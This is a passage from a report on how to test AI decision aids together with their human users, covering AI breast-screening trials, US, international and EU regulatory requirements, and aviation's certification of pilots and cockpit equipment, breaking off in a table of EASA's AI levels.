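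A decrease in interval cancers would have been hard to prove in a trial of this size in any case. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. If a quarter of those 93 were visible at screening, catching every visible cancer would have left about 70. By a rough calculation, even that difference would have narrowly missed statistical significance.

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found. The published percentages imply that screening detected about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. If both groups had had 93 interval cancers, the extra detections alone would have raised sensitivity from 74% to 78%.

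Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared before the next round, so most of the extra cancers were probably not about to surface as interval cancers. Some would have been found a year or two later at the next screening, while others might never have caused illness, in which case treatment was unnecessary. Later screening rounds can help to tell these apart, because earlier detection should leave fewer cancers to find next time.

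The interval cancers themselves show some hopeful signs. The AI group had fewer that were invasive (75 versus 89), fewer that were larger than two centimetres or otherwise advanced (38 versus 48), and fewer that were outside the least aggressive common subtype (43 versus 59). Gommers and colleagues only describe these differences and do not claim that they are statistically significant.

### Germany, Britain and Norway

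In Germany's PRAIM study, which kept both radiologists, Eisemann and colleagues found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI software and 5.7 without it. PRAIM's result is less likely than MASAI's to depend on one group of radiologists, because PRAIM covered 12 screening sites while one hospital unit did all the reading for MASAI.

PRAIM was not randomized. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two radiologists had chosen to read it with the software. Radiologists who liked the software may have been better readers, or may have used it more on certain examinations. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for who the readers were and what the AI had predicted, but could not adjust for unrecorded reasons for choosing the software. Their main results also cover only cancers found at screening, so they cannot show whether AI-supported reading missed fewer cancers.

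Britain's trial will be larger than either. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported its launch on November 23, with nearly 700,000 women due to take part over three years. The trial, called EDITH, is often described as a test of AI as the second reader, but the registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), lists three processes, which the organisers assign at random to whole clinic days:

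- Two human experts read each mammogram, as now.
- One human expert reads it, and the AI then looks for cancers the expert may have missed.
- The AI scores it first. One expert reads it if the score is low and two if it is high, and both cases come with the AI's result in view.

When readers disagree on a recall, a third expert or a panel decides, so an AI second reader can send a woman's images to arbitration but cannot recall her by itself. Mammograms that the software can't handle, for instance because of breast implants, go to two human readers but still count towards the process assigned that day. The result therefore fairly reflects how each process would run, including its failures.

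The government hopes that AI will let one specialist do the reading that now takes two, according to *World leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched*. The motive is a shortfall of clinical radiologists in the UK, which *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* puts at 30%. The Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the trial in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* but warned that it won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

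EDITH's organisers would regard one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women as a meaningful gain, a figure they took from MASAI, and would accept at most two extra recalls per 1,000. The first analysis will come before the interval cancers are known, so it will leave open the same question about missed cancers as MASAI's early safety check did.

Two Norwegian trials may help explain why such processes work. MASAI changed both the number of readers and the information they saw, so it can't show how much each change contributed. In the first Norwegian trial, which needs about 140,000 women, the AI's score decides whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram, but the radiologists do not see the AI's output until a consensus meeting. In the second, with about 40,000 women, they see it from the start (Norwegian Institute of Public Health, *AIMS Norway*). The comparison will be imperfect because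 the trials run in different regions and the second gives more examinations to a single reader.

### Mammograms that nobody reads

All these programmes keep at least one human reader for every mammogram. No randomized trial appears to have reported results yet for a process in which the AI closes some cases without a human reading the mammogram, as Vara's certificate allows.

Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, discuss estimates from a Norwegian study of past records from 30,724 three-dimensional mammography examinations. If radiologists had read only the examinations the AI rated as high risk, human reading would have fallen by about 70%, and 2.7% of the cancers found at screening would have been missed.

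MASAI's early results were similar. Letting the AI close every examination it scored from 1 to 7 would have removed about two-thirds of the readings that remained in the AI group and missed at most 6 of the 244 detected cancers. But radiologists have information that the software lacks. Of the 440 recalls among examinations with a single reader, 114 were made because the woman had reported a symptom such as a lump. A programme that let the AI close cases would need another way to act on those reports.

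MASAI does not show how well the AI would do if it also decided whom to recall. The radiologists recalled only 416 of the 2,875 women with a score of 10, and half of those recalled had cancer. Recalling all 2,875 would have raised the recall rate from 2.2% to about 7%. Recalling only the 490 women in the top 1% would have found at least 136 cancers, far fewer than the 244 that radiologists and software found together. A threshold between these two might do better, but the trial did not test one.

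The closest evidence from a working programme is ScreenTrustCAD, the Swedish study of AI as a replacement for the second reader. Ciurescu and colleagues report that even AI alone was non-inferior to two radiologists, with a detection ratio of 0.98 (0.93 to 1.04). However, the AI was alone only at the first reading, and radiologists at a consensus discussion still decided whether to recall the women it had flagged. Two radiologists also read the same women's mammograms, so the study cannot show how many interval cancers would have followed if the AI had been the only first reader.

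### Applying the results to other software and countries

Pooling these studies does not show how AI performs in screening generally. Ciurescu and colleagues combined MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and a Korean study and got a detection ratio of 1.13 (interval 0.83 to 1.55), but they advise against using this figure because the studies addressed different questions.

The same product can also perform differently from one version to the next. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that, in Norwegian records, this version gave its highest score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, while version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rules, the newer version would send more of these cancers to two radiologists, which is probably an improvement. But both versions gave the highest score to about 45%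 of interval cancers, so the newer version may not reduce the number of cancers that screening misses.

Lång and colleagues caution that MASAI's results may not hold where most readers are less experienced. Of the trial's 16 radiologists, 14 had more than five years' experience in breast imaging, and 12 read at least 5,000 examinations a year. US rules require only 960 over two years. Lång and colleagues also note that radiologists might come to rely too much on the software over time, which a 20-month trial may not reveal.

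The United States differs most in the comparator, since one radiologist normally reads each mammogram there. MASAI reduced radiologists' workload by removing second readings that American clinics don't do. If those clinics copied the process, they would have to add a second reading for the 7% of examinations with the highest score. They might detect more additional cancers than Sweden did, because a single reader finds about 0.44 fewer cancers per 1,000 women than two readers do, according to a meta-analysis that Lång and colleagues cite. But American radiologists also raise many more false alarms, affecting about 8.5% of women without cancer in the study by Lehman and colleagues, compared with 1.5% in MASAI. The Swedish result doesn't show how AI scores would change the American rate.

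The Korean study, AI-STREAM, is closer to American practice because only one reader interprets each mammogram in the programme it studied. Readers detected 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.01 without it, with no significant change in recalls. But the study compared readings of the same mammograms with and without AI instead of assigning women at random to different processes. In that respect it is more like the Texas test of CAD than MASAI.

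## Which comparison an acceptance test should use, and what medical-device rules ask for

A trial such as MASAI, which enrolled more than 100,000 women and followed them for two years, is too slow and expensive for most acceptance decisions. Regulators mostly rely on smaller tests, which can measure the AI alone, clinicians using the AI, or both.

### The case for testing the human and AI together

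The argument for testing clinicians and software together has three premises. First, an acceptance test should measure what will happen to patients. Second, when clinicians make the final decision, the software's output affects patients only through that decision. Third, the software's accuracy is a poor guide to how accurate those decisions will be. If all three are true, the test should measure the decisions clinicians make when they can see the output.

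Experiments support the last premise well, having found two problems that a test of the AI alone would have missed. Physicians can fail to benefit from a good algorithm. In the first GPT-4 trial, those who could use the model scored far below the model alone and about the same as physicians without it. An AI's errors can also mislead clinicians, as they did in the liver-cancer experiment.

A manufacturer affects what clinicians do with its product by deciding when the output appears, what it looks like, what training comes with it and which users to sell it to. The manufacturer might still object to the first premise, because regulators approve products and a tired radiologist ignoring the output is not a defect in the product. Staffing and fatigue are the hospital's responsibility, which is a reason for the hospital to run its own check as well.

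A more serious problem is that a reader study, which uses an enriched test set and puts no patients at stake, does not measure the deployed process either. Computer-aided detection looked useful in an early test with radiologists, then failed to find more cancers in everyday practice. But a test of the software alone would have given even less evidence of whether radiologists would benefit from it. This history is a reason to treat reader-study results as provisional and to keep measuring after adoption.

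### The case for testing the AI alone

Software changes often, and a test of the AI alone is easy to repeat after each change. If 20 radiologists each read 300 cases with and without the AI, their 12,000 readings take 200 hours at a minute each, plus a washout period of at least four weeks. A computer can run a new version on the same 300 stored images overnight. Users of the breast-screening model whose recall rate shifted after an update could have run the old and new versions on the same mammograms and seen the shift before it affected any woman.

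A better AI does not guarantee a better team, which weakens this argument. Suppose an AI gets 900 of 1,000 cases right, and its reviewers keep 97% of the right answers and correct 60 of the 100 wrong ones. The team gets 933 right. An update then fixes 30 obvious errors that reviewers used to catch. The AI now gets 930 right, but reviewers can spot only 30 of the remaining 70 errors, so the team gets 932. If the AI's better record also makes reviewers less watchful, and they correct only 15 errors, the team gets 917.

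Retesting the AI alone is therefore most useful as a warning. If the AI's score falls, or it gets different cases wrong, that is a reason to repeat the reader study. A higher score does not show that patients will benefit. The retest also fails as a warning if developers have tuned the software to the stored cases, or if the hospital has since bought a different scanner.

Another advantage of testing the AI alone is that the result does not depend on which clinicians the researchers recruited. Experienced radiologists usually resist wrong suggestions better than inexperienced ones, so a manufacturer could make its product look safer by recruiting experts. However, buyers need to know how the product's performance varies with the user. Recruiting clinicians who resemble the intended users, and reporting the results for each group, deals with the problem better than testing without clinicians.

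Finally, the AI's own output helps to show where an error began. Suppose two products are each tested on 100 cancers, and radiologists find 80 with either one:

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cancers the AI flagged | 70 | 95 |
| Flagged cancers the radiologists accepted | 68 | 79 |
| Unflagged cancers the radiologists found | 12 | 1 |
| Total found | 80 | 80 |

With product A, the AI failed to flag 18 of the 20 cancers that the radiologists missed, so a better algorithm could help. With product B, the radiologists dismissed 16 cancers that the AI had flagged, so its maker should work on the display or the radiologists' training. The assisted result is the same for both products. Telling these problems apart requires a record of the AI's output and the radiologists' decision on every case, because overall scores do not show which cancers the AI and the radiologists each missed.

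### Whether the team should also have to match the AI

The argument for also comparing the team with the AI alone is that a test against only unaided humans can pass a wasteful design. Suppose unaided clinicians get 800 of 1,000 cases right, the AI alone gets 950, and clinicians with the AI get 820. The product passes, yet the team makes 130 more errors than the AI alone. If nobody has to report that gap, the manufacturer has little reason to close it.

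The usual reply is that the AI alone may not be a real alternative. Using it alone may be unlawful, because the regulator has permitted the software only as an aid. The AI may also do only part of the radiologist's job. In MASAI, radiologists recalled some women because of a reported symptom, which was information the software did not have. A radiologist who checks an X-ray for lung nodules may also notice a broken rib, but a score for nodules does not include that finding.

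The point about incompleteness is good, but a test that scores the whole task would address it. The legal point is weaker. It covers what a hospital may do today, but it can't settle what the rules should be, because regulators can change them.

A better reason not to require clinicians using the AI to match the AI alone is that a manufacturer could meet this condition of approval by selling a worse AI. If the AI in the example got only 810 cases right and clinicians using it got 815, the product would pass, but patients would be slightly worse off than with the product that failed. In the pooled experiments, too, teams outperformed both the human alone and the AI alone mostly when the AI was the weaker of the two.

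The comparison is more useful as a figure that manufacturers have to report and explain. A buyer who saw a large shortfall would know that clinicians are not getting the benefit of the software, but not whether to automate the decision or redesign the assistance.

### US rules for radiology and eye-screening software

The FDA places most of this software in Class II, its middle category of risk. Manufacturers of Class II devices must meet "special controls", requirements written for one type of device. eCFR, the continuously updated online edition of US federal regulations, sets out these controls for detection aids, for triage software and for products that both detect and diagnose. eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* covers aids for judging whether a lesion looks cancerous, and eCFR's *Diagnostic Devices* covers software that screens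 photographs of the retina.

| Type of software | Results for the AI alone | Results for clinicians with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Detection aid | Required | Must show an improvement |
| Diagnosis aid for suspected cancer | Required | Must show an improvement |
| Combined detection and diagnosis | Required | Must show an improvement |
| Triage | Required | Not required, but must show effective triage |
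| Retinal screening | Required | Not required |

For the three kinds of aid, the decisive comparison is between clinicians using the AI and clinicians working without it. The manufacturer also has to measure the AI alone, but the regulations set no minimum score. The AI does not have to match human experts, although publicity for these products often centers on claims that it does. An aid less accurate than radiologists can therefore qualify if radiologists improve when they use it, as people did with the bird classifier.

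The rule for combined detection and diagnosis is the most explicit of the three. It requires manufacturers to report the device's independent performance separately from that of its users. The readers in the test must also match the intended users in training, certification and years of experience, so a manufacturer cannot use experts to test a product meant for generalists. The rules for detection aids and combined products list standalone tests, side-by-side comparisons and reader studies "as applicable", which appears to let the FDA accept less than a full reader study for some products.

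The manufacturer of *triage software* must show that it sorts the queue effectively, for example that clinicians review urgent scans sooner. Innolitics reproduces the FDA's clearance of one such tool, Lunit INSIGHT CXR Triage, which checks chest X-rays for fluid around the lungs or a collapsed lung. Clinicians are not supposed to base decisions on its result alone. RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence-based Software*, a chapter for regulatory professionals, advises manufacturers to stress in their applications that triage tools only flag and prioritize patients.

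Leaving out assisted accuracy makes sense if a flag changes only the order in which radiologists read scans. But a radiologist who opens an unflagged scan may infer that the AI found nothing urgent. In the chest X-ray experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, radiologists missed far more cancers when given the label "normal". The effect of a missing flag is probably smaller, because it is a weaker signal than an explicit "normal", but the triage rule does not require anyone to measure it.

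Retinal screening software gives a result without a specialist reading the image. The FDA created this device category when it authorized IDx-DR, according to its *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR*. Manufacturers must report sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values under the expected conditions of use. They must also measure how much the results vary with the camera and its operator, provide a training programme for operators, and test whether the training works.

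So even here, the system being tested includes a person. An excellent algorithm can fail on a blurred photograph, and a test on clean archived images would miss that. The regulation sets no minimum sensitivity and does not require a comparison with eye doctors, so the FDA must decide what performance is acceptable.

None of the FDA's four radiology categories fits software that closes cases without a radiologist reading them, which Vara's 2026 certificate allows in Europe. Triage software must leave every scan in the queue. Detection aids and combined products may not replace the clinician's review, and users of diagnosis aids make the diagnostic decisions themselves. A US manufacturer of software that closes cases on its own would probably have to ask the FDA for a new category, as the maker of IDx-DR did.

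How the FDA checks this evidence could also change. According to the American College of Radiology (ACR), a manufacturer petitioned the agency in October 2025 to let companies sell some products in all four radiology categories without notifying it first, subject to added special controls. If the FDA agrees, hospitals will have more reason to check the test results themselves.

### Decision-support software outside the device rules

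Some software can reach clinicians without meeting any of these requirements. In 2016 Congress removed certain decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) recounts. The agency explains how it interprets the exemption in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a nonbinding guidance document issued on January 29. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

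- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart tracings.
- It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

Software that analyzes X-rays or pathology slides fails the first condition and remains a device. A language model that uses symptoms and laboratory results to suggest diagnoses to a doctor could meet all four, depending on its design and intended use. One of the guidance document's examples is software that uses this kind of information to list possible diagnoses for a professional to review and finalize.

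The FDA considers automation bias under the last condition. It considers the bias worse when people have to act urgently, and a professional is then unlikely to have time to review the software's reasoning, so it does not exempt software for time-critical decisions. For other software, it recommends a plain-language account of the method, the data and the validation studies. Some developers may also need to test whether users can review the recommendations.

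The exemption treats the opportunity to check a recommendation as a safeguard but does not require evidence that professionals check well. In the Seoul experiment with chest images, readers were more likely to accept a wrong suggestion when it came with better reasons, so an explanation that helps software qualify for the exemption could also make its errors more persuasive. Physicians using GPT-5.4 also had the opposite problem and left out many appropriate actions it had suggested. A reader study or randomized trial could measure both effects, but exempt software does not need one.

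Brady and colleagues also suggest that a model whose workings are hard to follow may need stronger proof of performance, such as results from several hospitals. That is sensible, but a model with a clear explanation still needs substantial proof.

Software that gives recommendations to patients does not qualify for the exemption, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some software. The distinction is consistent with the British experiment in which members of the public identified conditions no better with a language model than without one.

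### International principles on the human-AI team

Regulators in several countries have endorsed testing the human-AI team. The first joint statement, MHRA's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2021), came from the British, Canadian and US agencies. In the seventh of its ten principles, the agencies wanted developers to emphasize the performance of the team, and not only that of the model, when a model has a "human in the loop", meaning a person who takes part in the decision.

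The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, revised the list in *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025). The seventh principle now applies to AI devices generally. Under it, developers should assess the device where people will use it, including the performance of the human-AI team, "rather than just the device in isolation". They should consider users' skills, users' understanding of the output, the device's degree of autonomy, the potential for overreliance, and both normal use and foreseeable misuse.

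The word "just" leaves the test of the AI alone in place. Other principles in the IMDRF list support that test by calling for test data that are independent of the training data and for monitoring after release. The revision may be slightly weaker on retraining, though. In 2021 the MHRA and its partners were concerned with how retraining might affect the model "as it is used by the human-AI team". The 2025 text mentions only the model's safety and performance, although an update can improve the model without improving the team's performance.

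These principles are not binding and set no pass mark. A manufacturer could follow the seventh by carefully measuring the performance of the human-AI team, even if the team did worse than the software alone. Work on more detailed advice continues. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from April, builds on the ten principles and includes examples of common evaluation measures.

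### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union approaches the same problem through human oversight. Under Article 14 of its AI Act, developers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them, as the European Commission's *Article 14* summarizes. According to the wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies. They must also be able "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the law calls automation bias.

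Article 14 does not apply to medical devices yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the Act's obligations through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The stated reasons include delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up the national bodies that will assess compliance. The obligations for high-risk AI in regulated products now apply from August 2, 2028, and the law firm Cobalt lists medical devices among those products. Those for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, apply from December 2, 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The EU has not changed the wording of *Article 14* since adopting it.

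The AI Act's effect on medical devices could still change before 2028, because the European Union has let the Commission limit particular requirements of the Act where existing product law already gives equivalent protection.

Article 14 is also a weak test of performance, because it concerns what overseers are able to understand and do, and does not require anyone to measure how accurate they are with the AI. A radiologist can know about automation bias and still miss a tumour that the software left unmarked. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* adds that a duty of awareness will be hard to enforce, and that the Act, by focusing on the companies that provide AI, does not adequately address design and working context as causes of the bias. This criticism fits the experiments, in which the timing and format of the output often mattered and even very experienced readers followed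 wrong suggestions.

### No requirement to match the AI alone

None of these US regulations, international principles or oversight provisions requires the team to do at least as well as the AI alone. The US rules for aids come closest, because manufacturers must produce results for both. Suppose a detection aid alone finds 90% of cancers, and radiologists find 75% without it and 80% with it, all with the same specificity. This shows that the aid improves radiologists' detection, but the rules don't require the manufacturer to explain why radiologists using the aid still find 10 percentage points fewer cancers than the aid alone.

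The rules also do not require manufacturers to use the same cases for both tests. If the standalone test contained easier cancers, that alone might explain the 10-point gap. Using the same cases for both tests, with the AI's threshold set as it will be in practice, would make the comparison fair at little extra cost.

### Matching the test to the job

Brady and colleagues note that the analysis can change depending on whether the AI reads before, alongside or after the radiologist, or only sorts the queue. An acceptance test should compare whatever produces the final decision in that arrangement with what patients would get without the AI. The AI's standalone score is worth recording in every arrangement, to check updates and trace errors.

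| Role of the AI | Unit to test | Comparator | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice beside the image | Clinician with AI | Clinician without AI, with the AI's own score reported | Reader study with typical users, then monitoring in practice |
| Prompt after the first read | Clinician with AI, up to the final decision | Clinician who expects no prompt | Reader study that withholds the AI on random cases |
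| Triage that reorders the queue | The whole queue, including unflagged scans | The usual reading order | Time to review, and disease missed on unflagged scans |
| Filter that closes normal cases | The whole workflow, plus the AI alone on closed cases | Human reading of every case | Trial that follows up patients whose cases the AI closed |
| Replacement for the second reader | One reader, the AI and the arbitration procedure | Two readers and the same procedure | Randomized trial that counts interval cancers |
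| Sole decision-maker | The AI with the people and equipment that supply its input | The care patients would otherwise get | Field test with ordinary operators, repeated after major updates |
| Language model advising a physician | Physician with the model | Physician with the usual references | Randomized trial in which physicians gather the facts and write the questions |
| Chatbot for patients | Patient with the chatbot | Patient using their usual sources | Randomized trial with members of the public |

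## How aviation certifies pilots and machines together

A medical AI usually assists a clinician who could do the job without it, whereas an airliner's crew relies on automatic systems for most of the flight. Aviation authorities therefore approve cockpit equipment for use by a particular kind of crew.

Approvals of small business jets can tie pilot and machine closely together. *D-8 Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025), a study for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), describes the approvals of three such jets. Each may fly with two pilots, or with one pilot plus specified equipment. In the Honda HA-420, a lone pilot needs a working autopilot and handbooks of normal and emergency procedures. Owners may not significantly change the cockpit without permission, because the approval is based on the layout that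 EASA evaluated.

Manufacturers of large airliners must likewise show that the minimum crew can handle the workload of flying, navigating, communicating, avoiding collisions, monitoring the aircraft and making command decisions. A separate operating rule requires two pilots on commercial flights in these aircraft, partly because a single accident could kill many people.

### What manufacturers must show about cockpit equipment

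The main rule on how equipment and crew work together is number 25.1302. EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* reproduces it with the guidance that came with it. The manufacturer has to show that qualified pilots, trained on the equipment, can safely do the tasks it is meant for. This must hold for each item alone and in combination with the rest of the cockpit. The rule has four parts:

- The crew has the controls and information it needs.
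- These are clear, within reach in the time available, and show the crew the effects of its actions.
- The equipment behaves predictably and lets the crew intervene.
- As far as practicable, the crew can manage the errors that one can reasonably expect in service.

The last part covers errors such as selecting the wrong mode, but not clumsy manual flying or deliberate harm. The manufacturer can meet this requirement with a design that helps the crew notice and undo an error, makes its effects obvious and harmless, or makes it harder to commit. On many aircraft, for example, a pilot who disconnects an electrical generator's drive cannot reconnect it in flight, so a guard covers the switch.

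Under 25.1302, the standard is whether the crew can do its job safely. Unlike the US rules for detection aids in radiology, it does not require proof that people do better with the equipment than without it. This means no one has to settle on the right comparator, but a manufacturer can comply without finding out whether crews make more errors with a new display than with the old one.

A manufacturer can provide some of the evidence on paper, by describing the design or arguing that it resembles one already approved. EASA warns that arguments from similarity need care, because two features approved on different aircraft may be incompatible in the same cockpit. The manufacturer can also examine the crew's tasks for opportunities for error. *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024), from the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), sets out a method for predicting errors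 of omission and commission in normal and abnormal conditions.

These analyses seldom estimate the probability of an error. According to EASA's guidance, no validated method can reliably predict how often crews will make a given error, and a manufacturer that wants to use such estimates has to justify them. The remaining evidence comes from watching pilots use the equipment.

### Simulator trials with three to five crews

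The European, US, Canadian and Brazilian authorities used a joint group called CATA (Certification Authorities for Large Transport Aircraft) to agree on how to run these trials. Crews fly realistic scenarios in a simulator, a test rig or the aircraft itself. Scenario designers add events likely to expose problems, such as a system failure, bad weather or an unexpected request from air traffic control.

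A trained observer records errors, hesitation, slow responses, unexpected strategies and what the pilots say to each other. Afterwards the observer interviews the crew, without leading questions, to find out what they intended and why. A questionnaire alone is not enough, because pilots don't notice all their own mistakes. The crew must not know which failures are coming, and the organisers have to make clear that they are testing the cockpit, not the pilots.

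CATA does not accept a trial with a single crew, because pilots differ too much. The minimum is three to five crews, and CATA recommends using as many as practicable. That is still a small number. If a design problem trips up a share *p* of all crews, the chance that at least one of *n* crews reveals it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ:

| Share of crews affected | Chance of seeing it with 3 crews | With 5 crews | With 20 crews |
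|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% | 66% | 83% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 14% | 23% | 64% |
| 1% | 3% | 5% | 18% |

A test with five crews will probably expose a common problem but miss a rare one. If all five crews fly a scenario without error, the true error rate could still be as high as 45% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). Showing at the same confidence level that fewer than 1% of crews err would take about 300 crews, all flying without error.

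The calculation somewhat understates how well the method finds problems, since a crew that hesitates can reveal a problem without making the error. CATA also expects repeated trials during development, with design changes between them, and generally rejects a plan that relies on one trial at the end. But the trials are meant to find faults in the design, not to measure how reliable the crew is. EASA considers it infeasible to set a maximum error frequency for them, and notes that a trial without errors may only mean that the scenarios were too simple.

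The choice of pilots matters as much here as the choice of readers in a radiology experiment. GAMA's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025) distinguishes the manufacturer's pilots, the authority's pilots, and *operational pilots*, who fly for airlines and other customers. Operational pilots most closely match the eventual users. Test pilots have usually flown many aircraft types and trained to spot design faults, so they may cope with a failure that would confuse an airline crew.

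Official guidance calls for a representative set of pilots but gives no detailed criteria for selecting them, so GAMA wrote its own. GAMA recommends considering pilots' language, culture, body size, flying experience and previous aircraft, but acknowledges that recruiting such a group is costly. CATA lets the manufacturer's own pilots take part if they behave like ordinary airline pilots, which is difficult for someone who may have helped to develop the system.

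### The assumed crew response in the Boeing 737 MAX

Crew behaviour also enters certification through the *safety assessment*, in which the manufacturer lists what could fail and how severe the effects would be. The more severe the effects, the rarer the failure must be. As a rough guide, a failure with "major" effects, such as a significant increase in crew workload, may occur no more than once in 100,000 flight hours. A failure with catastrophic effects may occur no more than once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause it.

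The severity of a failure often depends on how the crew responds. Suppose a system misbehaves once in a million flight hours. If every crew copes, the effect is major, and the system misbehaves a tenth as often as the limit for major effects allows. If one crew in 50 loses control, the same system causes a fatal accident every 50 million flight hours, which is 20 times the limit for such accidents. To stay within that limit, at most one crew in 1,000 could lose control, and a trial with five crews cannot show that the rate is that low.

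Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people after an assumption of this kind proved wrong. Boeing had added software called MCAS that pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and in both accidents that sensor gave false readings, so MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly.

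Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. It assumed that pilots would recognise the unwanted movement within seconds, counter it with switches on the control column and, if necessary, cut off power to the motor that moved the tail. Boeing therefore rated the hazard as major, which permitted a design that depended on a single sensor. A catastrophic rating would have ruled out that design.

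Boeing had tested the assumption with pilots in a simulator, but the US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that those tests reproduced only the unwanted movement, not the sensor failure that would cause it. A false sensor reading also made the control column shake and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude. The crews in the accidents had to identify the cause amid these alarms, which the pilots in the simulator had not faced.

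Testing more crews in the simulator would not have fixed this, because they would all have flown the same incomplete scenario. A radiology experiment can have a similar flaw if researchers plant false marks on images but leave out the interruptions and competing findings of a working day.

The accidents led regulators and industry to examine such assumptions more closely. GAMA (2023) reviewed the official recommendations that followed and sorted those about human factors into twelve topics, including assumptions about the crew, pilots' response times and the use of representative pilots in tests. The International Federation of Airworthiness quotes EASA's admission that crews may in practice recognise, interpret and respond to a failure differently from how manufacturers assumed they would.

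EASA has since drawn up a memorandum that gives manufacturers a structured method for validating their assumptions about crew behaviour, including how pilots recognise a failure and work out what is wrong. The International Federation of Airworthiness' *Human Factors Consideration in Aircraft and System Functional Hazard Assessments* summarises the memorandum. The method addresses the error in the MAX assessment more directly than a larger sample would.

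### How pilots' responses change the value of a collision warning

An airborne collision avoidance system tracks nearby aircraft and, if one comes dangerously close, tells the pilots to climb or descend. Engineers express its benefit as a *risk ratio*, the collision risk with the system divided by the collision risk without it. A ratio of 0.1 means the system reduces collision risk by 90%.

The risk ratio depends on whether pilots follow the system's instruction. Suppose the ratio is 0.05 when they do, and 0.01 with an improved version. If pilots ignore the instruction, the risk is the same as without the system. If they manoeuvre the opposite way, suppose the risk doubles.

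| Pilots' responses | Current version | Improved version |
|---|---:|---:|
| All follow | 0.050 | 0.010 |
| 90% follow, 10% ignore | 0.145 | 0.109 |
| 80% follow, 15% ignore, 5% do the opposite | 0.290 | 0.258 |

(The figures are invented to show the arithmetic.)

The improvement removes four-fifths of the remaining risk with perfect compliance but only a quarter with 90% compliance, because most of the remaining collisions then come from pilots who ignored the instruction. An engineer who tested the algorithm alone would overestimate both the current protection and the value of the upgrade. The same holds for an AI that reads mammograms, if radiologists dismiss some of its correct flags.

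A crew made the opposite manoeuvre in July 2002, when a passenger jet and a cargo plane collided over Überlingen in southern Germany. The systems on both aircraft had given correct and compatible instructions. The cargo crew followed their instruction to descend. The passenger jet's system instructed its crew to climb, but they obeyed an air traffic controller who had told them to descend. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

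### Comparing assumptions with what crews do in service

Trials before certification can miss rare problems, so EASA also wants manufacturers to learn from events in service. Its draft memorandum *Analysis of occurrence reports and determination of possible unsafe conditions* (2023) describes how a manufacturer should examine a reported event to which the crew's action or inaction contributed. EASA's *Final Certification Memorandum CM-21.A-A-003* has since replaced the draft.

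Under the draft, the manufacturer first collects information about the event, such as the weather, the procedures in use and recorded flight data. It then compares what the crew did with what it assumed about crews during certification. If the crew behaved differently, the manufacturer treats this as a human performance issue and looks for the cause in the cockpit design, the procedures, the training or a combination. Finally, it judges whether the problem could make the aircraft unsafe. If so, it has to inform EASA, which can order a correction for the whole fleet.

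Suppose the manufacturer assumed that crews would silence a certain alarm and switch to a backup system, but in three reported events the crew switched off the backup by mistake. Under EASA's method, the manufacturer has to consider whether the crews were careless, and also whether the two switches look alike or the checklist lists them in a confusing order. The draft warns against settling on a single cause too soon.

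The memorandum is guidance, not law, although manufacturers have a legal duty to investigate events and report unsafe conditions. The method also works only if airlines report what happened. In its bulletin for airlines, *Reporting of Occurrences Involving Human Interventions Linked to Flight Deck Design* (2024), EASA therefore asks for reports of events in which the crew's actions may have been connected to design, procedures or training. A crew that corrects a mistake before it has consequences may see little reason to report it.

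Hospitals could adopt the same method for AI, but they would first need a written statement of how clinicians should respond to the output. For example, a manufacturer might assume that radiologists reject at least half of the AI's false marks. A hospital could then check that figure against its own records and investigate any shortfall before anyone was harmed.

### EASA's levels of AI and its proposed rules

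EU rules for air traffic services define a *functional system* as a combination of procedures, human resources and equipment. A provider that changes any part of this system has to assess the effect on safety. If a provider gives its controllers an AI that predicts aircraft trajectories, the assessment therefore has to cover the controllers and their procedures as well as the software.

For AI in aviation generally, EASA classifies systems by how they divide the work with the human. EASA (2026) describes the scheme in a paper for a September conference of civil aviation directors. Level 0 covers background processing of information that has no link to decisions. The other levels each have two parts:

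| Level | Role of the AI | Who has authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | Helps to gather and analyse information | The human |
| 1B, assistance | Helps the human to decide | The human |
| 2A, cooperation | Carries out decisions and actions as the human directs | The human |
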